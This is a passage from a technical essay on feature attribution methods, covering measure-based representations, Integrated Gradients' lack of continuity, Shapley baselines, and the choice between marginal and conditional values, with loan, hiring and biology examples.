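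They present the multiplication as a way to give the scores a magnitude, but linearity requires some such factor anyway. Cutting the box in half across $x_2$ gives two models that add up to the original, so feature 1's scores on the halves must add up to its score on the whole box. Under the first rule each half gives 1, for a total of 2 instead of 1, whereas the lengths of the halves add up to the length of the whole.

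To get from boxes to a general model, lay a grid over the square and replace the model with a step function, which takes the model's value at the lower-left corner of each cell throughout that cell. By linearity, the score of the step function is the sum of the cells' scores, each multiplied by the value on that cell. Then refine the grid. The step functions approach any continuous model, and the scores approach

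$$\left(\int_0^1 f(x_1,t)\,dt,\;\int_0^1 f(t,x_2)\,dt\right)$$

For the running example, $f = x_1x_2^2$ at the input $(1,1)$, a 10 by 10 grid gives $(0.26, 0.36)$, a 100 by 100 grid gives $(0.33, 0.49)$, and the limit is $(\tfrac13,\tfrac12)$. This is partial dependence, an older method that fixes one feature and averages the output over the values of the others, which are weighted equally here.

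The attribution now depends on the box scores, and there are several defensible ways to choose them. Take the box $0.7 < x_1 \le 1$, $0.2 < x_2 \le 1$, with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$. The rule of Taimeskhanov and Garreau gives $(0.8, 0.3)$, with the higher score going to the condition that is harder to meet. The Shapley value gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, because the output is 1 only if both conditions hold. IG gives $(1,0)$ once steep slopes replace the box's edges, because the straight line from baseline to input meets the condition on $x_2$ first and the output changes only when $x_1$ reaches 0.7. If a box spans the whole range of $x_1$, the rule of Taimeskhanov and Garreau gives $x_1$ a score of $d-c$, even though the model ignores $x_1$.

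Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derive IG from products of powers instead of boxes, and *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) extends their derivation to methods that score groups of interacting features. The box construction needs a stronger continuity condition than their derivation, which compares a model only with its own Taylor approximations.

### One measure per feature

The limit at the end of the construction is valid only if similar models get similar scores. Taimeskhanov and Garreau therefore require the method to be continuous in the model. If the largest difference in output between $f_m$ and $f$, over the whole input space, shrinks to zero, then the scores of $f_m$ must approach those of $f$. For a linear method, this is equivalent to requiring a constant $L$ such that changing every output by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the scores by at most $L\varepsilon$.

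Linearity and continuity together determine the form of the method. By the Riesz–Markov theorem, every such method for continuous models on $[0,1]^n$ can only be

$$a_j(f,x,x') = \int_{[0,1]^n} f(y)\,d\mu_j(y)$$

with exactly one finite signed measure $\mu_j$ for each feature. The measures may change with the input and the baseline, but not with the model. The weight that $\mu_j$ gives to a box is the score of feature $j$ for that box, so fixing the box scores fixes the method. The smallest speed limit for feature $j$ is the total weight in $\mu_j$, with negative weight counted as positive.

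Choosing a method of this kind is therefore the same as choosing $n$ measures, and the theorem allows any finite signed measures. For example, the measure for every feature could put all its weight on the point $(0,\dots,0)$, so that every feature's importance is the model's output at that point. Describing a method by its measures is useful because it makes explicit which outputs count towards each score and by how much.

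Taimeskhanov and Garreau recover several familiar scores this way:

| Measure for feature $j$ | Resulting score |
|---|---|
| The data distribution, given the value $x_j$ | Average output over cases that share the value $x_j$ |
| $x_j$ fixed, each other feature drawn independently | Average output if the features were independent |
| $x_j$ fixed, the other features drawn together | Partial dependence |
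| Weight 2, spread evenly over axis $j$, other features at 0 | The coefficient $w_j$ of a linear model $w \cdot x$ |
| Weight 1 on the point with $x_j$ in place $j$ and 0 elsewhere | $w_jx_j$ for the same linear model |

The first three measures differ only when features depend on each other, and the choice among them depends on the user's question. The last two work only for the models they were made for. An intercept $b$ in the linear model adds $2b$ to every score under the fourth measure and $b$ under the fifth. For the model $x_1x_2^2$, both measures give $(0,0)$ because the output is zero everywhere on both axes.

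### The formula for ReLU networks

A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and on each region $P$ it is an affine function $c_P\cdot x + b_P$. The average of an affine function over a region is its value at the region's centre of mass, so for non-negative measures the integral turns into a sum:

$$a_j = \sum_P \mu_j(P)\,\bigl(c_P\cdot m_P + b_P\bigr)$$

Here $m_P$ is the centre of mass of $P$ under $\mu_j$. For example, we can score feature 1 of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ at the input $(\tfrac12,1)$ by evenly weighted partial dependence, which puts all the weight on the line $x_1=\tfrac12$. Half of the weight falls where $x_2<\tfrac12$ and the output is 0. The other half has its centre of mass at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac34)$, where the output is $\tfrac14$, so the score is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac18$.

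Decision trees and random forests are even easier because they are already finite sums of boxes, so no limit is needed. A deep network can have far too many regions to list. Taimeskhanov and Garreau's software approximates the integral by random sampling or a sum over a grid.

When a measure is signed, a region whose positive and negative weights cancel can still contribute to the score, and the general formula has an extra term for this. Taimeskhanov and Garreau also give a shorter formula for convex regions, which multiplies each region's total weight by the output at its centre of mass, but it is wrong for signed measures. For example, let $f = x_1$, and let $\mu_1$ put weight $1$ on $(1,0)$ and $-1$ on $(0,0)$. The score is 1, but the only region has a total weight of 0, so the shorter formula gives 0.

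### The axioms as conditions on the measures

Since the measures are unique, completeness is a condition on their sum:

$$\mu_1 + \dots + \mu_n = \delta_x - \delta_{x'}$$

where $\delta_x$ is a unit weight at $x$. Everywhere except at the input and the baseline, the weights of the different features have to cancel.

The dummy axiom requires $\int g\,d\mu_j = 0$ for every function $g$ that ignores feature $j$. This means that when the input space is projected along axis $j$, the positive and negative weight in $\mu_j$ must cancel at every point of the projection. Implementation invariance requires no condition on $\mu_j$, because the integral depends only on the model's outputs.

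The Shapley value with a single baseline passes both tests. For two features, with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, it uses only the four corners of the square:

| Corner | Output of $x_1x_2^2$ | Weight in $\mu_1$ | Weight in $\mu_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 0 | $-\tfrac12$ | $-\tfrac12$ | $-1$ |
| $(1,0)$ | 0 | $+\tfrac12$ | $-\tfrac12$ | $0$ |
| $(0,1)$ | 0 | $-\tfrac12$ | $+\tfrac12$ | $0$ |
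| $(1,1)$ | 1 | $+\tfrac12$ | $+\tfrac12$ | $+1$ |

The last column has weight 1 at the input, −1 at the baseline and 0 elsewhere, so completeness holds. A function that ignores $x_1$ has equal values at $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, and equal values at $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. The weights in $\mu_1$ cancel within each pair, so feature 1 gets zero. The same check works for feature 2. In the example, only the corner $(1,1)$ has a non-zero output, and the scores are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

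Other weights on the corners also satisfy both axioms. If $\mu_1$ has weight $c$ at $(1,1)$, the dummy axiom requires $-c$ at $(0,1)$, and completeness then requires $1-c$ at $(1,0)$ and $c-1$ at $(0,0)$. The scores on the example are $(c,\,1-c)$. For $c$ between 0 and 1, these are weighted averages of the scores from the two paths along the edges, and $c=2$ gives $(2,-1)$, the scores from the path that first goes once around the square. The two axioms therefore leave $c$ free even when all the weight is on the four corners, and measures that use the rest of the square have more freedom.

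Evenly weighted partial dependence fails both tests. At $(1,1)$, $\mu_1$ spreads a unit weight along the edge $x_1=1$ and $\mu_2$ does the same along $x_2=1$. Neither measure has negative weights, so nothing cancels. If a model always outputs 5, the method gives every feature a score of 5, although no feature has any effect. In the running example, the scores $(\tfrac13,\tfrac12)$ sum to $\tfrac56$ instead of 1. No method with non-negative measures can satisfy the dummy axiom unless all its scores are zero, because the features of a constant model must score zero, which requires each measure to have zero total weight.

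Subtracting the model's average output from each score makes the dummy axiom hold for every model, because a function that ignores $x_1$ has the same average along the edge $x_1=1$ as over the whole square. Completeness still fails. The average of $x_1x_2^2$ over the square is $\tfrac16$, so the scores become $(\tfrac16,\tfrac13)$, which add up to $\tfrac12$.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau accept the loss of both axioms, and argue that the axioms are too rigid because small changes to them produce contradictions. One change is to remove the baseline from completeness, so that the scores sum to $f(x)$. The scores for a constant model equal to 5 must then sum to 5, but the dummy axiom makes each one zero. Another is to give a feature a score of zero whenever it doesn't affect the output near the input. A step function is flat on both sides of the step, so all the scores would be zero even though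 the output differs from its value at the baseline. A third is to give interchangeable features equal scores even when their values differ. For $x_1+x_2$ at $(1,3)$ with a zero baseline, the original axioms fix the scores at $(1,3)$, which rules out an equal split.

These contradictions are a problem only for the altered axioms. The original axioms are consistent, since the Shapley value satisfies them, and the first contradiction is a reason to use a baseline. A better argument for dropping the dummy axiom would be a use in which the features of a constant model should get positive scores, but it is hard to think of one.

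### Why Integrated Gradients does not fit

IG is linear, so it could only fall outside the Riesz–Markov theorem by failing continuity. It does fail, as this family of models shows:

$$f_k(x_1,x_2) = \frac1k\,\sin\bigl(k^2(x_1-x_2)\bigr)$$

The output never exceeds $1/k$ in size, so the models approach zero uniformly as $k$ grows. The partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $k\cos(k^2(x_1-x_2))$. On the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ the two features are equal, the cosine is 1, and the derivative is $k$ all the way. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $-k$. The IG scores are therefore

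$$(k,\,-k)$$

which grow without limit while the model vanishes. They sum to zero, as completeness requires, because the output is 0 at both ends of the line. No set of finite measures on the outputs can produce these scores.

Adding $f_{100}$ to the running example changes each output by at most 0.01, but it moves the IG scores from $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$ to about $(100.3, -99.3)$. The Shapley scores move by less than 0.01 each. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) prove a general bound of this kind in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. If two models' outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the difference between their vectors of Shapley scores has length at most $2\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$. Each $\mu_j$ contains one unit of positive and one unit of negative weight, so each score changes by at most $2\varepsilon$, and the $n$ changes form a vector no longer than $2\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$.

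Replacing IG's diagonal path with a staircase of $m$ small steps, each moving $x_1$ first and then $x_2$, shows where its measures fail. The integral of the derivative along each move is the difference between two outputs, so the staircase method fits the theorem, with $m$ weights of $+1$ and $m$ weights of $-1$ for each feature. In the running example, the score of $x_1$ is $0$ for one step, $0.285$ for ten and $0.328$ for a hundred, approaching IG's $\tfrac13$. For smooth models, the staircase scores converge to those of IG, but the total weight $2m$ grows without limit, and so does the method's sensitivity to small changes in the outputs.

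How much this matters depends on the models. No change to $x_1$ alone can move the output of $f_{100}$ by more than 0.02, so a score of 100 doesn't correspond to any effect that a user could produce. Trained networks may seldom contain such ripples. If the difference between two models has curvature below $M$ along each axis, and their outputs differ by at most a small $\varepsilon$, then their partial derivatives differ by at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon M}$, and so do their IG scores for inputs in the unit box. Smooth models with nearly equal outputs therefore get nearly equal IG scores. This bound doesn't cover ReLU networks, because they have creases where curvature is unbounded.

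People can also create these ripples deliberately. Lin and colleagues cite work in which researchers altered networks to produce gradient-based attributions of their choosing. Shapley scores can be manipulated too, but the attacker has to change the outputs substantially at some of the points that carry weight. These points mix values from the input with values from the baseline, and may not resemble anything in the data.

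### How close complete methods stay to gradient times input

The main reason Taimeskhanov and Garreau give for leaving the axioms behind is a theorem that all methods with linearity, completeness and the dummy axiom resemble gradient times input. The proof expands the model around any point $x_0$:

$$f(z) = f(x_0) + \nabla f(x_0)\cdot(z-x_0) + R(z)$$

The dummy axiom assigns the constant part zero attribution. The linear part is a sum of functions of single features, so the axioms fix feature $j$'s score for this part at $\partial_j f(x_0)\,(x_j-x'_j)$. This is gradient times input when $x_0$ is the input and the baseline is zero. Methods that satisfy the axioms can therefore differ only in how they attribute the remainder $R$.

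To control the remainder, the theorem needs the speed limit $L$ again, now for the whole vector of scores. Let $M$ be the largest curvature of the model on $[0,1]^n$, measured by the operator norm of the matrix of second derivatives. The remainder is at most $nM/2$, so its scores form a vector of length at most

$$\frac{L\,n\,M}{2}$$

For a linear model, $M=0$ and all these methods agree. The bound quickly becomes loose as the model departs from linearity. In the running example, $M$ is about 3.24. The Shapley constant $L=2\sqrt2$ gives a bound of about 9.2, while the actual distance between $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and gradient times input, $(1,2)$, is 1.6. For $n$ features, the bound with the Shapley constant is $n^{3/2}M$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so the bound is about 58 million times $M$.

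The theorem also does not favour gradient times input over the alternatives, because the point $x_0$ is arbitrary and the same bound holds for the gradient at the baseline or at the centre of the box. When the bound is small, the gradient hardly changes across the input space, so it matters little where a method evaluates it.

The sine models show that the theorem does not apply to IG, which satisfies the axioms but lacks the required continuity. A model of size $1/k$ gets scores of size $k$, so $L$ would have to be at least $k^2$ for every $k$. Taimeskhanov and Garreau nonetheless present their result as covering any method that satisfies the axioms, and cite earlier findings that IG behaves like gradient times input on deep ReLU networks.

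For smooth models their conclusion about IG can be rescued by a direct argument. The gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, and the average distance from the input along the straight line is half the line's length, so IG lies within

$$\frac{\sqrt n\,M}{2}$$

of the gradient at the input times $x-x'$. This is much tighter than the general bound. In the running example it allows a distance of 2.3, and the actual distance is 1.5.

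Neither bound carries over to ReLU networks. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest smoothing the network and then gradually reducing the smoothing, but the curvature at a crease then grows without limit. No such bound could hold, because on the flat-topped function every complete method gives 1 and gradient times input gives 0. If attributions on a trained ReLU network do resemble gradient times input, the reason is a property of that network and has to be found by experiment.

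### Weighting contributions instead of outputs

Fanale's GRALIS framework makes room for IG by placing the weights one step later. It first computes marginal contributions of a feature and then weights those:

$$a_i = \int_Q w_i(q)\,\Delta_i(q)\,d\nu(q)$$

The index $q$ runs over a space $Q$ that depends on the method, $\Delta_i(q)$ is the contribution of feature $i$ in situation $q$, and $\nu$ is a fixed reference measure on $Q$.

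| Method | What $q$ runs over | Contribution $\Delta_i(q)$ | Weight $w_i(q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Subsets of the other features | Change in output when feature $i$ joins | Share of orders in which that subset comes first |
| IG | Points on the straight line | Partial derivative at the point | $x_i-x'_i$ |
| LIME | Altered copies of the input | Output on the copy | Set by a local linear regression |

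LIME fits a linear model to the outputs on altered copies of the input and uses the coefficients as scores. Its contributions are plain outputs, so if the copies and the regression formula are fixed, the theorem about measures on outputs would also apply to it. IG fits only the new form. The sine model is no longer a problem, because its contribution for feature 1 is $k$ at every point of the line, and a large contribution may have a large score.

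The theorem behind GRALIS is a version of Riesz's result for functions whose squares have a finite integral. If the score is linear and continuous in the contributions, a unique weight function represents it. Fanale calls this form necessary, but only after the space $Q$ and the kind of contribution have been fixed, and the proof treats one feature at a time. Little remains to prove once those choices are made. For example, if $Q$ has a single element and the contribution is the finished score, every linear method fits with a weight of 1. The substantive decision is whether to count derivatives, differences or outputs, and it is made before the theorem is applied.

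This form is less general than a measure in one respect, because a weight function alone cannot put all its weight on one point of a continuous line. Gradient times input uses the derivative only at $\alpha=1$, so it fits the form only if the reference measure already has weight there. Fanale notes the same limit for path methods, where a measure can put all its weight on a single path but a weight function can do so only if the reference measure already gives that path weight.

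Fanale also uses the framework to build a new method, which combines subsets with gradients. For each subset of the other features, it moves that subset and feature $i$ together from the baseline to their input values, holds the rest at the baseline, and integrates the derivative for feature $i$ on the way. It then averages over subsets with the Shapley weights. In the running example, a feature that moves alone contributes nothing. When both move together the integrals are IG's $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$, and each counts for half, so the scores are

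$$\left(\tfrac16,\tfrac13\right)$$

This is exactly half of the change in output. More generally, Fanale proves that in models where no feature appears with a power above one, the scores for an interaction among $d$ features sum to only $1/d$ of its true value. On a test function with three pairwise interactions, the scores sum to 8.5 instead of 11.

The full method adds a second set of weights, which are larger for subsets close to the baseline. For $x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,2)$, the scores are about $0.12$ and $0.38$ when these weights have unit width. The Shapley value gives each feature 1, since the output is zero if either is missing. Fanale reports that, on images of breast tissue, the sum of the scores differs from the total that completeness requires by about 0.40.

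## Fitting the measure to the question an application asks

The axioms do not mention the person who will read the scores. Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021) object to this in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*. Researchers usually call the properties of their proposed methods desirable, and Hancox-Li and Kumar ask to whom and for what purpose. In their example, an explanation that points to features nobody can change is useless to a person who wants a different decision, but it may help a data scientist decide which features to keep. The purpose might therefore also determine the measure. A user would then derive the weights from the question before computing any scores, instead of trying several measures and keeping the one that does best on a test.

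### The comparison behind a loan refusal

Suppose a lender scores applicants with

$$f = 2\cdot\text{income} + 3\cdot\text{history}$$

where history rates past repayments. The lender refuses someone at $(2,4)$, whose score is 16, and this person wants to know the main reason, which US lenders must give in an adverse action notice. The model is linear, so every method in Friedman's family gives a feature its coefficient times its distance from the baseline. Only the baseline is left to choose.

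| Baseline | Output at baseline | Income | History | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No income, no history: $(0,0)$ | 0 | $+4$ | $+12$ | $+16$ |
| Approved applicants averaging $(6,5)$ | 27 | $-8$ | $-3$ | $-11$ |
| Approved applicants averaging $(2.5,7)$ | 26 | $-1$ | $-9$ | $-10$ |

All three rows satisfy completeness. Against the zero baseline, both features count in the applicant's favour, which is correct but doesn't help someone who has been refused. Income is the main reason for the refusal when the baseline is the first group of approved applicants, and history is the main reason when it is the second group.

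Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee drew attention to this kind of reversal in 2020. According to Sarpong and Commey's summary of their work, IG with a zero baseline and IG with a mean baseline can disagree on the sign of most features for the same model and input. Sarpong and Commey don't consider this a failure, because different baselines suit different questions. They object to researchers leaving the baseline unstated or presenting one set of scores as the only correct one.

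*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) makes choosing a baseline the first step of an explanation. It draws on psychological research that found people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. For example, if a student asks why an essay got a B+, the answer should compare it only with essays that got an A−. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) also interprets Shapley values as contrastive statements.

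Merrick and Taly tried this on a model of defaults on loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender. They set a threshold that accepts 15% of applications and explained the refusal of a borrower with a high income. The model predicted a default risk of 0.28 for this borrower.

| References | Average output | Credit score | Address | Income | Recently opened accounts | Debt-to-income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
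| All applications | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applications | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Recently opened accounts rank first with either set of references. Credit score, income and debt look irrelevant when the references include other refused applicants, but together they account for about a third of the gap when the refused applicant is compared only with accepted ones.

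The applicant's question therefore rules out some baselines, including the zero baseline and the average over everyone who applied. It does not choose among approved applicants. If the lender's approved customers are a mixture of the two groups in the first example, with a share $w$ from the richer group, the average scores are

$$(-1-7w,\; -9+6w)$$

and income overtakes history as the main reason once $w$ passes $8/13$, or about 62%. The reason for a refusal can thus change because the lender has attracted wealthier customers, even though the model and the applicant are the same as before.

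Merrick and Taly want the person receiving the explanation to choose the references. In practice the lender has the data and will probably choose them. A lender who can use any baseline can produce any pair of scores $(s_1,s_2)$ for the applicant at $(2,4)$ by choosing $(2-s_1/2,\;4-s_2/3)$. Requiring the references to be real approved customers makes this harder but does not prevent it. A lender who wants to avoid discussing income can pick approved customers with the same income as the applicant, so that the whole difference is attributed to history.

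Matching the baseline to the input on some features can also be reasonable. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) recommends a baseline that agrees with the applicant on features such as age, so that only features the applicant can change receive a score. This suits someone who wants advice on how to get the loan, but it can't reveal age discrimination, because age gets a score of zero however heavily the model penalises it.

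### One reference or a whole population

A comparison with a group requires many baselines. Expected gradients averages IG over a reference distribution $D$, so its measure covers both the baselines $x'$ and the points on the line from each baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \int \mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')\,dD(x')$$

The scores sum to the model's output at the input minus its average output over $D$. Merrick and Taly prove the corresponding result for the Shapley value, that the scores against a reference distribution are the average of the scores against each of its members.

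For a linear model, averaging attributions over the references gives the same result as using the average reference as a single baseline. For other models the two can differ, as in the running example $x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$ with $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ as equally likely references. IG gives $(0,1)$ against the first and $(1,0)$ against the second, for an average of $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Using their midpoint $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ as a single baseline gives $(\tfrac{7}{24},\tfrac{14}{24})$, so the second feature gets twice as much attribution as the first instead of an equal share. The average reference may also describe someone who could not exist, such as a customer whose 0-or-1 mortgage indicator is 0.5.

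Averaging has its own drawback, because scores of opposite sign cancel. Merrick and Taly studied a model that predicts whether an adult earns over $50,000. For a well-educated person with a surprisingly low prediction, education got an average score of −0.01. When they clustered the references by the scores they produced, education scored −0.15 against one cluster, −0.47 against another and +0.08 against a third, which contained more references than the other two combined. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average score of only 3 for a prediction of 210 rentals, yet it had the largest score against more than 60% of the references.

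The average is also uncertain when it comes from a sample. In the bicycle model, the 95% confidence interval for the hour's average attribution ran from −36 to 15 with 100 references, and from 0 to 5.1 with the full test set. Merrick and Taly point out that the standard software warned users who supplied more than 100 references.

A reference distribution that ignores the data can be worse than a small sample. When Merrick and Taly drew references uniformly from the range of each feature in the income model, capital gains received a score of −0.79 and nearly all other features scored close to zero. Like over 90% of the people in the data, the person being scored had no capital gains. Uniform sampling gave almost every reference a large gain, so the scores compared this person with a population unlike the one in the data.

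### Marginal and conditional distributions

For Shapley values, a reference population leaves another choice open. The method needs the model's output when only the features in a set $S$ are present, and it has to get values for the absent features from somewhere. The marginal version draws them from the population regardless of the features that are present. The conditional version draws them only from cases that agree with the input on $S$:

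$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Here $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. The two agree when the features are independent, but real features rarely are.

An extreme case shows the difference. Suppose we want to explain $f=x_1$ at the input $(1,1)$, where $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ in the data and both have mean 0.

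| Features present | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

When only $x_2$ is present, the marginal version draws $x_1$ at random and gets an average output of 0. In the conditional version, $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$. Averaging over the two orders gives marginal scores of $(1,0)$ and conditional scores of $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. For normally distributed features with equal variance and correlation $\rho$, the conditional scores are $(1-\rho/2,\;\rho/2)$, so a feature the model never uses gets a nonzero score whenever $\rho \neq 0$.

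Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an example of this kind to argue that the conditional version is a mistake. They separate a person's true features from the numbers that someone types into the program. Only the typed numbers cause the output. To find the effect of one of them, we should set it by hand and leave the others as they are, which in the notation of causal inference is an intervention:

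$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

This is the marginal version. It requires no knowledge of how income affects savings in the outside world, because the program's inputs don't affect each other. SHAP, the popular software for computing Shapley scores, used the conditional formula as its justification but approximated it with the marginal one. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was right and later attempts to improve it were misguided.

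They also explain how a method that uses Shapley values can violate the dummy axiom. The axiom applies to $v$, a function of sets of features. In the example, the conditional $v$ does depend on whether $x_2$ is present, so the Shapley value correctly gives $x_2$ credit. But users care about whether $f$ depends on $x_2$, which the theorem does not cover.

The objection to marginal values is that they depend on inputs that never occur. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional Shapley values, argues that the model's output at an implausible combination of features has little practical relevance. For example, if $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, the model $1001x_1-1000x_2$ gives the same output as $x_1$ on every case in the data, yet its marginal scores at $(1,1)$ are $(1001,-1000)$. Its conditional scores are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. When two features are exact copies, the conditional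 version gives each of them half of the output's difference from its average, however the model uses them, so it cannot distinguish a model that uses only $x_1$ from one that uses only $x_2$.

Merrick and Taly show what this means for a fairness check, using two models that recommend whom to hire as furniture movers. In the applicant pool, 10% are women who are poor lifters, 40% are men who are poor lifters and 50% are men who lift well. One model recommends every man, and the other recommends only men who lift well. Both recommend a man who lifts well, and each cell below gives his attribution scores for being male and for lifting.

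| How absent features get their values | Model that recommends all men | Model that recommends men who lift well |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | $(0.05,\;0.05)$ | $(0.028,\;0.472)$ |
| Marginal, absent features drawn together | $(0.10,\;0)$ | $(0.05,\;0.45)$ |
| Marginal, each absent feature drawn separately | $(0.10,\;0)$ | $(0.075,\;0.475)$ |
| Uniform over all combinations | $(0.50,\;0)$ | $(0.375,\;0.375)$ |

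The first model uses only sex, but the conditional scores make lifting look equally important. In the second model, sex and lifting are interchangeable, yet only the uniform distribution gives them equal scores. Merrick and Taly see the unequal scores as an artefact of the applicant pool. Janzing and colleagues discuss a similar case and defend the unequal scores, because a value close to the average does little to explain why a case departs from it. Their defence holds if the question is how this man differs from the other applicants, 90% of whom are also men.

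### Credit and biology

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the application. Marginal values, which they call "true to the model", suit someone who wants to know what a particular model does, while conditional values, which they call "true to the data", suit someone who uses the model to learn about the world. They support each claim with an experiment.

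The credit experiment used a logistic regression trained on Lending Club loans. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by their Shapley scores, set the top ten to their average values one after another, and recorded the fall in the predicted log odds of default. The marginal ranking produced a much faster fall. This result was almost inevitable, because for a model that is linear in the log odds, the marginal score is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is the coefficient and $\mu_i$ the average of the feature, which is exactly how much the log odds fall when the feature moves to its average. We learn little from the experiment about whether applicants are better served, because when a person earns more, other entries in their file usually change too.

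The biology experiment used real gene activity data from patients with a blood cancer and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 out of 1,000 genes plus noise. The model was a Lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by their conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores. This makes sense because, if the Lasso keeps the wrong gene from a group, the conditional scores still give some of the credit to the right one.

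Conditional scores also give credit to genes in the group that don't affect the outcome, though, because the scores rely only on correlation. Chen and colleagues found another way to get much the same benefit. They replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features, and computed marginal scores. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours. Someone who wants to learn about the world may therefore do better to change the model than the attribution method.

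Their third example, which has implications for discrimination, is a linear model trained on data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not in the model, but when they added it to the list of features to explain, the conditional version gave it some of the credit and gave the other features less. Chen and colleagues see this as a way to detect a model that relies on a forbidden feature through its correlates. Sundararajan and Najmi draw the opposite lesson, because if a fairness rule forbids the use of a feature and the model doesn't use it, a non-zero score will lead an auditor to a false accusation.

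The disagreement disappears once the auditor's question is specific enough. An auditor needs the marginal version to find out whether the program reads the column for sex, and the conditional version to find out whether an applicant's sex helps to predict the program's output. A regulator may well want both. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) combines the two versions in a single decomposition. In the example with exact copies, a simple split of this kind would give $(1,0)$ for the model's use of the features and $(-\tfrac12,+\tfrac12)$ for the dependence between them.

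A lender could abuse either version to hide what its model relies on. Under the marginal version, it can delete the column for sex, let the model infer sex from other columns, and truthfully report a score of zero. Under the conditional version, it can lower an embarrassing score by listing more features. If $f=x_1$ and the lender adds nine exact copies of $x_1$, the score of $x_1$ drops from 1 to $\tfrac1{10}$.

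This dependence on the list also explains a supposed failure of linearity that Sundararajan and Najmi report. They score $y^2$ with only $y$ listed and $x$ with only $x$ listed, and the results do not match the scores of $x+y^2$ with both listed. Linearity holds only if the list of features stays fixed. When both features are listed every time, $y$ gets 11.25 from $y^2$ and 2 from $x$, which add up to the 13.25 it gets from $x+y^2$.

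### Estimating the conditional distribution

Even a user with good reason to want conditional values has to estimate the distribution behind them. Using the data directly works poorly. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if no other case shares any of the applicant's exact values, any single feature identifies the applicant, and all features get equal scores whatever the model is. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of the ten features. The conditional version gave credit to the seven unused features, and after they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten received identical scores. Treating nearby values as equal avoids this, but the scores then depend on how close two values must be to count as equal.

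Recent papers disagree about whether to use conditional or marginal Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard but notes that the distribution is usually unknown. *InstaSHAP* (2025) also prefers the conditional version, arguing that marginal and single-baseline methods overemphasise the model's algebra at the expense of the statistics. Sarpong and Commey recommend the marginal version as the default for tabular data, adding a discussion of conditional values when the correlation is structural, such as when one column is a function of another.

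The names of these measures are confusing. Chen and colleagues call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational". *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) instead uses "interventional" for drawing the absent features according to the causal structure of the data, so that raising someone's income would also raise their savings if one causes the other. This comes closer to what an applicant could bring about, but it requires a causal model of the applicant's finances. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which compares both of Chen and colleagues' versions on four prediction tasks from US census data, lists Sundararajan and Najmi as proponents of the observational version, although they criticise it.

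### The distribution of interest

A baseline is unnecessary if the user only wants to know how sensitive the model is to a feature. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, define the influence of a feature as its average partial derivative over a distribution $P$ of inputs:

$$\chi_i(f,P)=\int \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\,dP(x)$$

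They call $P$ the distribution of interest. It may cover one input, all images of cats or the whole dataset, and the scores describe how the model treats those inputs. The user also picks the output to explain, called the quantity of interest. To explain why a network labelled a photograph "sports car" rather than "convertible", they used the difference between the outputs for the two labels. The part of the network with the most influence on that difference responded to the region around the car's hard top.

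Three axioms uniquely determine this formula. First, the influence of a feature in a linear model is its coefficient. Second, if two models have the same partial derivative for a feature everywhere in $P$, the feature has the same influence in both. Third, the influence over a mixture of distributions is the same mixture of the separate influences. The proof first finds the influence at a single point by comparing the model to a linear model with the same derivative there, then extends the result to $P$ by treating $P$ as a mixture of points. The axioms therefore determine the influence for any given $P$, but they don't determine which $P$ to use.

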